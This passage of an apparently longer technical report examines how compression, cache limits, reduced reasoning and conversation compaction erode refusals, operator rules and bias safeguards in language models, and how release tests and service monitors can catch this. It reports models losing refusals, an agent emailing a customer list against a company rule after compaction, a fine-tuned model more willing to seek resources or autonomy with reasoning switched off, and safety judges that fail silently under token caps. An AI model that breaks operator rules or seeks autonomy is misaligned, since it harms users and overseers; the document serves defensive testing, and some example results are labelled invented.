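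The formula did worse for generative judges, which are chat models that compare two replies and give a verdict. It underestimated how many verdicts would flip in two of six settings. For Qwen2.5-3B with simple 4-bit rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, and 37.6% did. Some verdicts flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where a normal curve predicts almost none. This matters for safety testing because the models that refuse requests and answer questions are also generative.

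Individual tokens fit the theory better. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) recorded about 100,000 token choices in each of two models, LLaDA and Dream, as they solved math problems with 4-bit weights and activations. These models fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. Where the margin was below 0.1, the choice flipped 47% of the time in LLaDA and 51% in Dream. A reply contains many such choices, and one early flip can change everything after it, which may be why whole replies are harder to predict.

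### The same build on easy and hard questions

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested Laya, an encoder with 421 million weights. It reads a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability without generating text. They compared its answers to questions in the formats it was trained on with its answers to general-knowledge and reasoning questions from public benchmarks. They measured the margin between the top option and the runner-up as the difference in log-probability, so a margin of 1 means the top option is 2.7 times as likely.

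| Questions | Median margin | Margins below 1 | Flipped at 6 bits | Flipped at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar formats | 5.7 | 4% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Public benchmarks | 0.7 | 59% | 5.9% | 21.4% |

The weights and the rounding were the same for both sets of questions, but answers to the questions with narrow margins changed about five times as often. A tester who used only familiar questions would have seriously underestimated how often answers changed. Accuracy would not have revealed it either. Of the 171 benchmark answers that changed at 4 bits, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another, so the number of correct answers fell by only four.

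The original margin is a better guide to what changes first than to what remains after severe damage. For individual questions, it predicted which answers would flip almost perfectly at 8 bits (AUROC of 0.99), well at 4 bits (0.91) and less well at 3 bits (0.78). With a quarter of the attention heads removed, the AUROC was 0.72.

### Whether stress shrinks margins or only disturbs them

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied 16 language models. As Khan and Tiwari describe their proposal, the margin after quantization is roughly

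m′ = c × m + b

with c usually below 1, and this line predicts the flip rates. Kaya reports that the study also found different effects on different kinds of decision, which is what a theory of which behavior fails first needs.

Shrinkage alone flips nothing. If a margin of 0.5 falls to 0.25, the same option still wins. It matters because the remaining noise becomes larger relative to the margin. If that noise has a standard deviation of s, then for a decision with a positive margin

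P(flip) = Φ(−(c × m + b)/s)

With a margin of 1 and s = 0.5, the chance of a flip is 2.3% if there is no shrinkage or offset. With a shrinkage factor of c = 0.8 and an offset of b = −0.3, the expected margin falls to 0.5 and the chance of a flip rises to 15.9%.

The evidence for shrinkage is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026), which tested a 4-bit version of the attention calculation, found narrower margins on TruthfulQA, even for questions that every version answered correctly. Khan and Tiwari found hardly any shrinkage when they rounded Laya's weights. The slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 while b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, so margins dropped on average instead of shrinking in proportion. At 3 bits, individual margins varied widely around that average. The line predicted flip rates to within 1.3 points for rounding but failed for layer deletion. After they deleted eight layers,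 c was 0.11 and the line predicted that 11.6% of the answers would flip, but only 2.4% did because the scores had moved closer together while mostly staying in the same order.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked at next-token choices that were already close. Across 372 compressed or otherwise altered model copies, the margins of these choices fell about as often as they rose (in the median copy, 50.4% fell). This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' proposal, because multiplying a margin near zero by 0.8 barely changes it. The result is harder to reconcile with an average drop like Laya's.

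Felicio also derived a rule for the total number of flips:

share of flips ≈ ρ × (average size of the change in margin) / 2

where ρ is the share of decisions per unit of margin close to zero. If ρ is 0.10 and the average change is 0.4, about 2% of the decisions flip. The 2 is there because only half of the changes push toward the alternative. Under this rule, a behavior's risk depends on how many of its decisions are nearly tied, and its average margin can be misleading.

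A narrower margin could also explain why two stresses might do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a refusal starts with a margin of 3σ and each stress lowers it by 1σ. One stress raises the chance of a flip from 0.1% to 2.3%, and both together raise it to 15.9%. This is only a prediction, and when Prasad and Pal combined quantization with a higher sampling temperature, the joint harm was usually no greater than the sum of the separate effects.

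### Refusal and bias

In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, Razan and Shivam (2026) tested the theory on refusals. According to Kaya, they compared real 4-bit rounding with random noise in the weights, measuring the effect on the first token's margin. The original model's weakest refusals were the ones that broke, as the theory predicts. But the noise model predicted too few flips, so real rounding was more harmful than noise.

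The pattern also holds for bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied 50 quantized models on 13 datasets and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without changing the overall bias score. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Different compression methods also tend to have trouble with the same inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on web text, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and found that the errors of the two methods in a pair had an average correlation of 0.82. Prompts that fail on one build are therefore good ones to try on the next, although this result from web text may not hold for safety prompts.

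None of this predicts whether a model will refuse more or less. In Kaya's experiments, reversing the sign of the rounding error reversed the estimated shift in refusals. Margins help predict which prompts' responses could change, and the particular error in a build determines whether most of those changes are toward or away from refusal. The theory therefore predicts churn much better than shift, and shift determines whether a behavior has degraded.

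### Agents that repeat their old mistakes

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark with a simulated user. Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.6 models ran retail and telecom tasks, and two older Qwen models ran only telecom tasks, with 456 runs for each combination of model, task type and precision. In the telecom tasks, the agents' usual mistake was calling a tool they didn't have.

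| Model on telecom tasks | Task score, 16-bit | Task score, 4-bit | Invalid tool calls, 16-bit | Invalid tool calls, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Gemma-4-31B made 649 invalid calls at 16 bits and 1,646 at 4 bits, about 2.5 times as many. Nearly all of the 4-bit version's invalid calls repeated the 16-bit version's mistakes, and only 0.18% named a tool that the 16-bit version had never called wrongly. The task score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per run and the agent usually recovered. Counting only runs that succeeded with at most two failed calls widened the gap between the two versions from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

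Jang and colleagues suggest that when the original model sometimes makes a mistake, its margin for avoiding that mistake is narrow, so rounding makes the mistake more frequent. Testers can therefore use the original model's logs, which already record these mistakes, to decide where to look. But an existing weakness doesn't show how much worse the problem will get. Gemma-4-26B-A4B started with almost the same error rate as Gemma-4-31B, and the increase in its errors was not statistically significant.

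Agents also have more chances to fail than a model that answers once. If each of ten independent decisions has a 2.3% chance of flipping, the chance that at least one flips is about 21%.

### Poor predictors

Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, most of which don't involve a close decision about safety. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build lost only about a quarter as much predictive accuracy as Qwen2.5-3B's (0.038 against 0.144 per token), but its compliance with jailbreak prompts changed far more. A low KL divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token, can also be misleading. Felicio found that the number of flipped tokens grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so a build with a hundredth of the divergence may still flip a tenth as many tokens.

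Total variation, which is half the summed difference between the two sets of probabilities, tracked flipped tokens much better. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of flipped tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation. Total variation works less well for layer deletion, which changed Laya's probabilities a lot but flipped few answers. It also reflects all changed tokens, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

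Bits per weight is not a reliable predictor either. Two of Kaya's builds of Qwen2.5-3B used 5.00 bits per weight. When replies were started with a compliant opening, one build produced harmful replies 4.1 points more often than the original model, and the other 1.2 points less often. Xu and colleagues rounded the cache and found that refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B but only at 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B.

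First-token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible opening words. It takes little compute, but using it in place of the margin can make the riskier of two models look safer. A model that opens with "I cannot" half the time and "Sorry" the other half has an entropy of 1 bit, although it always refuses. One that opens with "I cannot" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% has a lower entropy, 0.88 bits, and a real chance of complying. *Precision on Demand* (2026) points out that entropy can also be moderate when two tokens are nearly tied.

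The gap between the top two tokens has the same weakness if both begin a refusal. A better margin compares the total probability of refusing with the total probability of complying. A tester can estimate it by sampling responses. A model that refuses 95 times out of 100 has an estimated log-odds margin of ln(95/5) = 2.9, and one that refuses 60 times out of 100 has a margin of 0.4.

Movement along the refusal direction also predicts changes in behavior poorly. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved further from refusal on ordinary jailbreak prompts (−1.42) than when its reply started with compliant words (−0.80), but its behavior shifted only in the second case. Kadadekar tried four standard probes of models' internal states, and none separated the dangerous builds from the rest.

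### The order observed under each stress

No study has measured the margins of refusal, honesty and obedience to an operator in a single model, used them to predict which behavior fails first, second and third, and then tested that prediction under stress. The orders below come from comparing behaviors within individual studies. Blank cells mark missing comparisons.

| Stress | Degraded first or most | Held up better |
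|---|---|---|
| AWQ and GPTQ weights | Refusal | Avoiding stereotypes |
| 1-bit or 2-bit weights in three models | Avoiding stereotypes | Refusal |
| Individual weights removed | Following instructions | Factual knowledge |
| Whole layers removed | Tool calls and math | Refusal and following instructions |
| Rounded cache | Refusal and over-refusal together | |
| Evicted cache entries | The operator's confidentiality rule | The user's task |
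| Rules far from the reply | Language and formatting rules | Safety rules |
| Persistent user | Factual accuracy | Avoiding stereotypes |
| Summarized conversation | Company-specific rules | General safety norms |
| Less reasoning | | |

The two rows on weight precision contradict each other, and software differences may explain part of the losses in the AWQ and GPTQ builds. There is no reliable comparison of refusal with honesty, because the truthfulness measures used by Banterhearts and by von Rad and colleagues were too weak to support one.

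The clearest pattern is that eviction, distance and summarization mostly damaged rules that existed only in the conversation, while behavior learned in training held up better.

### When the rule is gone

The basic formula can't explain that pattern because it assumes that stress only adds noise to information the model still has. Deleting a rule removes its whole contribution to the margin, which shifts the margin in the same direction every time. Suppose a model prefers to decline a request by a margin of 3, and the operator's rule contributes 4 of that. Without the rule, the margin is −1, so the model complies even if the stress adds no noise. With σ = 1, the formula would predict a flip only 0.1% of the time.

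A wide margin of compliance before compaction does not ensure compliance afterward. The models in Chen's experiment obeyed every rule while it was in their context, but often broke rules after compaction. Once a rule is gone, compliance depends on the support that remains from training. Training still supports general norms, such as protecting private data, but may not support a company's ban on outside email. This would explain why compaction increased violations of company rules far more than violations of general norms.

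A tester can measure this dependence by deleting each rule in turn from the original model's prompt and running the same requests again. The rules whose violations increase most rely most on the prompt. The chance of losing a rule needs a separate test, because it depends on factors such as the rule's position and the eviction policy, which may drop most of one instruction and keep nearly all of another.

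Some cases are not clearly either blurring or loss. According to Papernotes' *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, 4-bit rounding makes a model's computations less precise but leaves them intact, while 2-bit rounding destroys some of their critical components. Margins should therefore predict which behavior fails first more reliably at 4 bits than at 2.

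A rule weakens with distance, but the model doesn't lose it entirely. Gemma-4-31B could still tell that a user's request conflicted with its language rule after it had stopped obeying the rule. In the formula, this would be a steady fall in b, not an increase in noise. Cutting the reasoning budget can instead prevent a model from working out that scattered fragments add up to a harmful request. The model then can't weigh the harm, even if it firmly refuses the same request when stated in full.

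When a rule may disappear, the overall risk combines the chance of losing it with the violation rates in both cases:

P(violation) = P(lost) × P(violation if lost) + P(kept) × P(violation if kept)

The summaries in Wang and colleagues' email agent lost the instruction in 75% of sessions, so the expected rate is 0.75 × 37% + 0.25 × 8%, or about 30%. If every summary had kept the instruction and nothing else had changed, the expected rate would have been about 8%, although that figure is based on only 25 sessions.

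## Release checks and monitoring in service

General quality scores and measurements of a model's internal state have not reliably predicted which behavior a build will lose, so the release decision must be based on tests of the exact build with the settings users will get. Xu and colleagues designed their cache study around an operator who monitors perplexity and accuracy but doesn't run a safety test for each cache setting, and who could therefore lose refusals without noticing.

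### What official guidance covers

In December 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223, a security standard for AI systems. It requires developers and operators to manage any security risk that arises when they add or change a configuration option, and to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. But it doesn't define a major update, and its provisions don't mention weight precision, cache settings or reasoning effort. An operator could review a switch to 4-bit weights on paper and decide it needs no full retest.

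In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of real use, grade every version in the same way, and check automatic scores against human judgments. However, the advice does not cover refusal tests, agent tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, which are most of the tests needed for a model under computational stress.

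Operators have even less guidance after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found no trusted standards for monitoring. Workshop participants wanted baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. Operators have to set these themselves for now. One participant said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly.

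### A release plan for a 4-bit assistant

Suppose a company safety-tested an assistant with 16-bit weights, short inputs and high reasoning effort. It now wants to serve a 4-bit build at low effort, with up to 100,000 tokens of documents. Testing every combination of the three settings would take eight runs, plus one for the null build. Four runs are enough for the release decision, and two more help to explain a failure:

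| Run | Weights | Input | Effort | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16-bit | Short | High | Always |
| Null build | 8-bit | Short | High | Always |
| Service, short input | 4-bit | Short | Low | Always |
| Service, long input | 4-bit | 100,000 tokens | Low | Always |
| Precision restored | 16-bit | 100,000 tokens | Low | If the long-input run fails |
| Effort restored | 4-bit | 100,000 tokens | High | If the long-input run fails |

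The last two runs each restore one setting, so the company can see which change would repair the service. Adding one stress at a time to the original would not show this, because stresses can do more harm together than separately.

If the server compresses its cache, the service runs should use the compressed cache too. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) warns that a low-bit cache can make a reasoning model repeat itself until it reaches the token limit, so the tester should count the replies that hit the limit.

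Each behavior gets its own set of prompts:

| Behavior | Prompts | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Plain harmful requests | Harmful help |
| Resistance to attack | Jailbreaks, encoded requests, objectives split into fragments | Harmful help |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests in the same styles | Refusal or no answer |
| Admitting ignorance | Questions that the documents don't answer, with answerable controls | Invented answer |
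| Resisting sycophancy | Facts, followed by a user's mistaken objection | Giving up a correct answer |
| Instruction hierarchy | Conflicts between instructions of different rank, with controls | Following the lower-ranking one |
| Avoiding bias | Questions about people, with no clue to the answer | Naming a group |

The company sets its limit before the test, for example a loss of 5 points on any behavior. A behavior passes only if the whole 90% interval for its loss lies below that limit, so an unclear result also blocks release. With 1,000 prompts and 15% churn, the interval extends 1.645 × √(0.15/1,000), or about 2 points, on either side of the observed loss, so an observed loss of up to about 3 points passes.

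Each behavior needs 1,000 prompts because testing seven behaviors in two service runs gives a sound build 14 chances to fail by bad luck. If the results are independent, a build with no real loss passes all 14 tests about 90% of the time with 1,000 prompts each, but only 39% of the time with 600. The risk of passing a damaged build needs no correction for multiple tests, because that build would still have to pass the test for the damaged behavior by chance. A limit of 10 points needs only 250 prompts, and may be acceptable for less dangerous behaviors if the company decides so in advance.

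The four main runs produce 28,000 replies. Sending 100,000 tokens of documents with each of the 7,000 long prompts would require processing 700 million document tokens. If each of 50 sets of documents is shared by 140 prompts and placed before them, the server can compute each set's cache once and reuse it. This cuts the total to about 5 million tokens plus the prompts. The tester must then treat prompts that share documents as a cluster when calculating uncertainty. A smaller run should put the documents after the request, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that two models declined faster when the request came first.

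Here are invented results for resistance to attack:

| Run | Safe replies | Loss in points (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | – | – |
| Null build | 87.6% | 0.4 (−1.6 to 2.4) | Pass |
| Service, short input | 86.5% | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) | Pass |
| Service, long input | 79.0% | 9.0 (7.0 to 11.0) | Block |
| Precision restored | 81.0% | 7.0 (5.0 to 9.0) | Block |
| Effort restored | 86.0% | 2.0 (0.0 to 4.0) | Pass |

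Low effort causes most of this loss, so the company could use high effort for long inputs and keep the 4-bit weights. This new configuration would need to be tested on all seven sets of prompts, because more reasoning may increase over-refusal.

A person should read every reply in which the service build helped with a request that the original refused. One seriously dangerous answer can justify blocking release, whatever the average. If the null build fails, the most likely cause is a mistake in the test setup, such as the wrong chat template.

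Models also need testing at low reasoning effort after any later change to their weights. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and measured how often the model turned down chances to gain resources or autonomy. With reasoning on, it turned them down 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. A few hundred tokens of reasoning masked most of the change, so an operator who tested only at high effort would have missed it. This damage came from fine-tuning, and compression may behave differently.

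### A quick screen based on how a model refuses

Kadadekar proposes a faster check for quantized builds, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). Safety-trained models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases, and the builds that lost refusals in Kadadekar's study also varied their wording more. The index compares four features of a build's refusals with the original's:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
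- the number of different openings, divided by the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings (their entropy)
- their average length in tokens

Kadadekar rescales the size of each change, so that the smallest in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and adds the results:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the rescaled change in one feature, and its weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. The number of different openings had the strongest correlation (−0.78). A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. Any build that scores 0.10 or above goes on to full safety tests.

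In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build's score of 0.43 only just put it in the high-risk band. Yet it had lost more refusals, as measured by keyword search, than any other build on Kadadekar's list of dangerous builds, so the score is a poor guide to how many refusals a build has lost.

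The 0.10 cutoff flagged 22 of the 45 compressed builds, including all 10 that Kadadekar classed as dangerous or borderline. The best single feature, the change in the number of different openings, also flagged 22 builds but caught 9 of the 10. Kadadekar chose the weights and cutoffs on these same builds, so the index will probably do worse on new ones. It still caught all 10 when Kadadekar left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights, but the features and cutoffs stayed the same, and other builds of the same model remained in the data. Even if the index had been tested on new builds, catching 10 out of 10 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

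The index caught one extra build, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, which was a borderline case. Its refusal rate by keyword count fell 11.4 points, just over the 10-point threshold in Kadadekar's definition of danger. The keyword count misses refusals in unfamiliar words, and the index measures changes in wording, so the index may partly be predicting when the keyword count will fail.

The index can miss a complete collapse in refusals. When Kadadekar tried it on published replies from a model that had refused nothing, the score was 0.0, or low risk, because there were no refusals to compare. Kadadekar treats such a case as insufficient data, and an operator should count it as a failure.

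RTSI doesn't save much time on a single build. By Kadadekar's totals, one build took roughly 20 minutes of graphics card time to answer all 468 safety prompts, and the judge took another 20 minutes. RTSI needs about 100 replies and no judge. It is worth using when there are dozens of builds of small models to sort, so that the riskiest get full tests first. Kadadekar advises recalibrating it for models above 13 billion weights, a different judge, multi-turn prompts, or prompts in other languages. The company with the 4-bit assistant has only one build to release, so it should go straight to the full tests.

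### Probes and alarms in service

A build that passed its tests can still change in service, for example when an engineer updates the engine or a server shrinks its cache under load. Scheduled probes help to detect such changes. The operator prepares conversations of several lengths, adds a test prompt to the end of each, and sends them through the live service. Because the conversations are artificial, nobody has to read a real user's chat or insert a test into one.

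*PRISM* (2026) describes a system for business chatbots that reruns its full set of tests every day to detect changes within 24 hours. If a test that used to pass fails, the system treats this as drift and starts repairing the prompt. In a service that samples its replies, this rule would cause frequent false alarms. If 1% of outcomes change by chance, a set of 200 tests will produce an average of two changed outcomes a day. An operator should first run the tests several times on an unchanged service and set the alarm threshold above the usual variation.

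Suppose the operator sends 200 probes a day at each of four depths: the first turn, the 20th, the 100th, and the first turn after compaction. At 15% churn, the operator can reliably detect a shift of 2.8 × √(0.15/200), or 7.7 points, from one day's results at one depth. Pooling a week of results, with different probes each day, lowers this to 2.9 points. Each depth needs its own alarm, since a 12-point loss at only one depth lowers the average across all four by just 3 points.

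*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. The fixed set shows which outcomes changed, and the fresh set guards against repairs that only work on familiar prompts. *RADE* measures drift by how often outcomes change type, such as from declining to answering. It notes that this measure misses a false answer that replaces a true one, because both are answers.

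Very easy probes are of little use for monitoring safety. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) adds simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, to each prompt and compares the answers with stored ones. A model could stop refusing many harmful requests and still answer these questions correctly.

Alarms on real traffic need care, because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the model refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall refusal rate is

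0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.94%

If the model starts refusing only 75% of harmful requests, the overall refusal rate falls to 1.74%, a change that ordinary variation would hide. If over-refusal doubles to 2%, the overall rate rises to 2.93%. An alarm on the overall rate would therefore detect new over-refusals but could easily miss a drop in refusals of harmful requests. The operator needs a separate classifier to sort requests into likely harmful and likely harmless, and an alarm on each group's refusal rate.

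| Monitor | What it can miss | Cost and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled probes | Failures unlike the probes | Computing time, mostly for long conversations; no user data |
| Refusal and over-refusal alarms | Harm spread over several innocent-looking messages | A second model reads users' requests |
| Check that standing instructions survive compaction | Rules that the model ignores, or that cache eviction has dropped | Very little; software can compare the text |
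| Error log for each agent step | Valid tool calls that do the wrong thing | Storage; logs may contain personal data |
| Record of every change to precision, cache or effort | Changes that a provider doesn't announce | Almost nothing |

The error log matters because tool calls can fail even when the task score is normal. The change record should also include the engine version, chat template and system prompt. ETSI recommends an audit log of this kind. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update, and advises testing each change separately before testing them together.

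Storing outcome categories instead of full conversations protects users' privacy but makes failures harder to investigate. Removing names isn't always enough to keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify the person using it. They also report that logs are often scattered over many servers, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened.

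### Detecting unannounced changes

Drift can occur in the traffic or in the model. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor for changes in traffic. A safety classifier gives each request a risk score, and the monitor compares the latest 100 scores with a stored reference sample:

D = the largest value, over all scores x, of |recent share at or below x − reference share at or below x|

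If 5% of the reference scores and 30% of the recent scores are above 0.5, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set using unchanged traffic.

The detector caught 86.8% of the changes, on average about 40 requests after they began. These changes were easy to detect because the traffic switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only 4% of the traffic changed, two other detectors needed about 930 requests. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on varied traffic until Leong recalibrated the threshold. An alarm of this kind shows that users are sending different requests, not that the model or the classifier has become worse.

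A customer who reaches a model through a provider's interface has the opposite problem, because the model can change while its name stays the same. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that sometimes stops putting nonstop flights first after a quiet update. Tools that track only errors and response times miss this change because nothing crashes. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the mix of helpful and harmful replies in long chats had reversed.

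*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames change detection as a statistical test of whether the model is the same as before, run at the lowest possible cost. Possible changes include quantization and a new system prompt. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting such changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a quantized copy can score almost the same as the original, and that a provider's undisclosed temperature setting could also explain a small drop in score.

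*API-TAIL* (2026) looks instead for replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. With a few hundred requests, costing cents, it can detect a provider that sends 10% of requests to a different model. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services tested. It does this by allowing for ordinary differences in how providers run a model, so it could miss serving changes that the customer may want to find. Small changes in precision are also hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), no method reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

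None of these audits shows whether a changed model is less safe, so a positive result is a reason to run the full set of safety probes immediately.

### Safety judges that run out of tokens

Monitors can suffer from computational stress too. Many operators use a second model as a safety judge, and a strict token cap is an obvious way to make it cheaper. In the same study, Leong gave three reasoning models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and told them to reply only with a risk score from 0 to 1:

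| Judge | Valid scores, 16-token cap | Valid scores, 500-token cap | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.981 | 0.018 |
| o4-mini | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

The average scores are from the 500-token runs, in which the judges separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Under the 16-token cap, hidden reasoning used every token, so the judges returned empty text with no error message.

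The effect of an empty reply from a judge depends on how the monitoring software scores it. Leong's program scored empty replies as 1.0, so some judges at first seemed to rate everything as dangerous. A program that scored them as 0 would have let every harmful prompt through.

Intermediate caps are riskier because the judge may fail mainly on harmful prompts. Leong found that o3 returned a score half the time at 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts, but needed 117 tokens to do so for harmful prompts with attack text attached. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies that nearly every harmless prompt would get a score, but only 13% of the harmful ones did. An operator who tested the judge on ordinary requests would think it worked, and if empty verdicts counted as safe, at least 87% of the harmful prompts would pass. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so harmfulness itself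 may not explain the difference.

According to the fitted curves, a judge needs a cap of 59 tokens to return a valid score 90% of the time on harmless prompts, and 164 on harmful ones. A larger cap isn't enough for every judge, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gave no usable score for any of ten harmful prompts even with at least 200 tokens.

Software should record an empty verdict as a failed check. It can retry with a larger cap and, if that fails, pass the case to a simpler classifier or a person, holding back any risky action in the meantime. The operator should also set an alarm on the share of empty verdicts and regularly test the judge with prompts known to be harmful. A second judge gives some protection if the first fails. Leong found that adding GPT-4.1 cost 22 cents per thousand requests and took a median of 1.2 seconds per request, though the two judges can run at the same time.

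### Choosing a response to an alarm

If an agent is deleting files or a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, the operator should pause or roll back the service before investigating. The first step in the investigation is to rerun the failed probes on the current service and on the last configuration that passed. If both now fail equally often, the judge or the probes may have changed, and rolling back the model won't help.

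| Response | When it fits | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Failures began after a recorded change | Needs a complete saved configuration and enough hardware to run it |
| Higher precision | Failures also occur in short, fresh chats, and a 16-bit copy avoids them | More memory and slower replies |
| Restated instructions | The rule is missing from the context, or far from the reply | Weaker against a persistent user |
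| Fresh session | The rule is present, but earlier replies have set a bad precedent | The user loses the conversation, and the model loses any warning signs in it |

ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. For a language model, this means the weights file, engine, chat template, cache settings, effort level and system prompt. Memory can be an obstacle, since 16-bit weights take up about 3.6 times as much of it as 4.5-bit weights. An operator who has filled the memory saved by the smaller weights with users' conversations would have to turn some users away during a rollback.

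When the cause isn't obvious, the operator can replay the failed conversation with one thing changed at a time. Suppose an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address after 60 turns, against the company's rule. With real email switched off, the operator replays the last request 20 times in each condition. These figures are invented:

| Replay | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 12 of 20 |
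| Higher-precision weights | 11 of 20 |
| Rule restated before the request | 1 of 20 |
| Fresh session with the rule and the request | 0 of 20 |

Precision makes almost no difference here. Restating the rule works nearly as well as starting again, and it keeps the user's work. The replay with nothing changed is essential because, if the agent breaks the rule only one time in ten, a single rerun will probably go well whatever the operator changes, making a useless repair look successful.

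If a user has mentioned suicide or another danger, the operator should carry a safety summary into the new session or pass the case to a person. An agent also needs a list of completed actions in the new session, so that it doesn't send the same payment twice.

After the repair, the operator adds the failed conversation to the fixed set of probes and writes several similar ones for the fresh set. If the service passes the old conversation but fails the new ones, the repair was too narrow.
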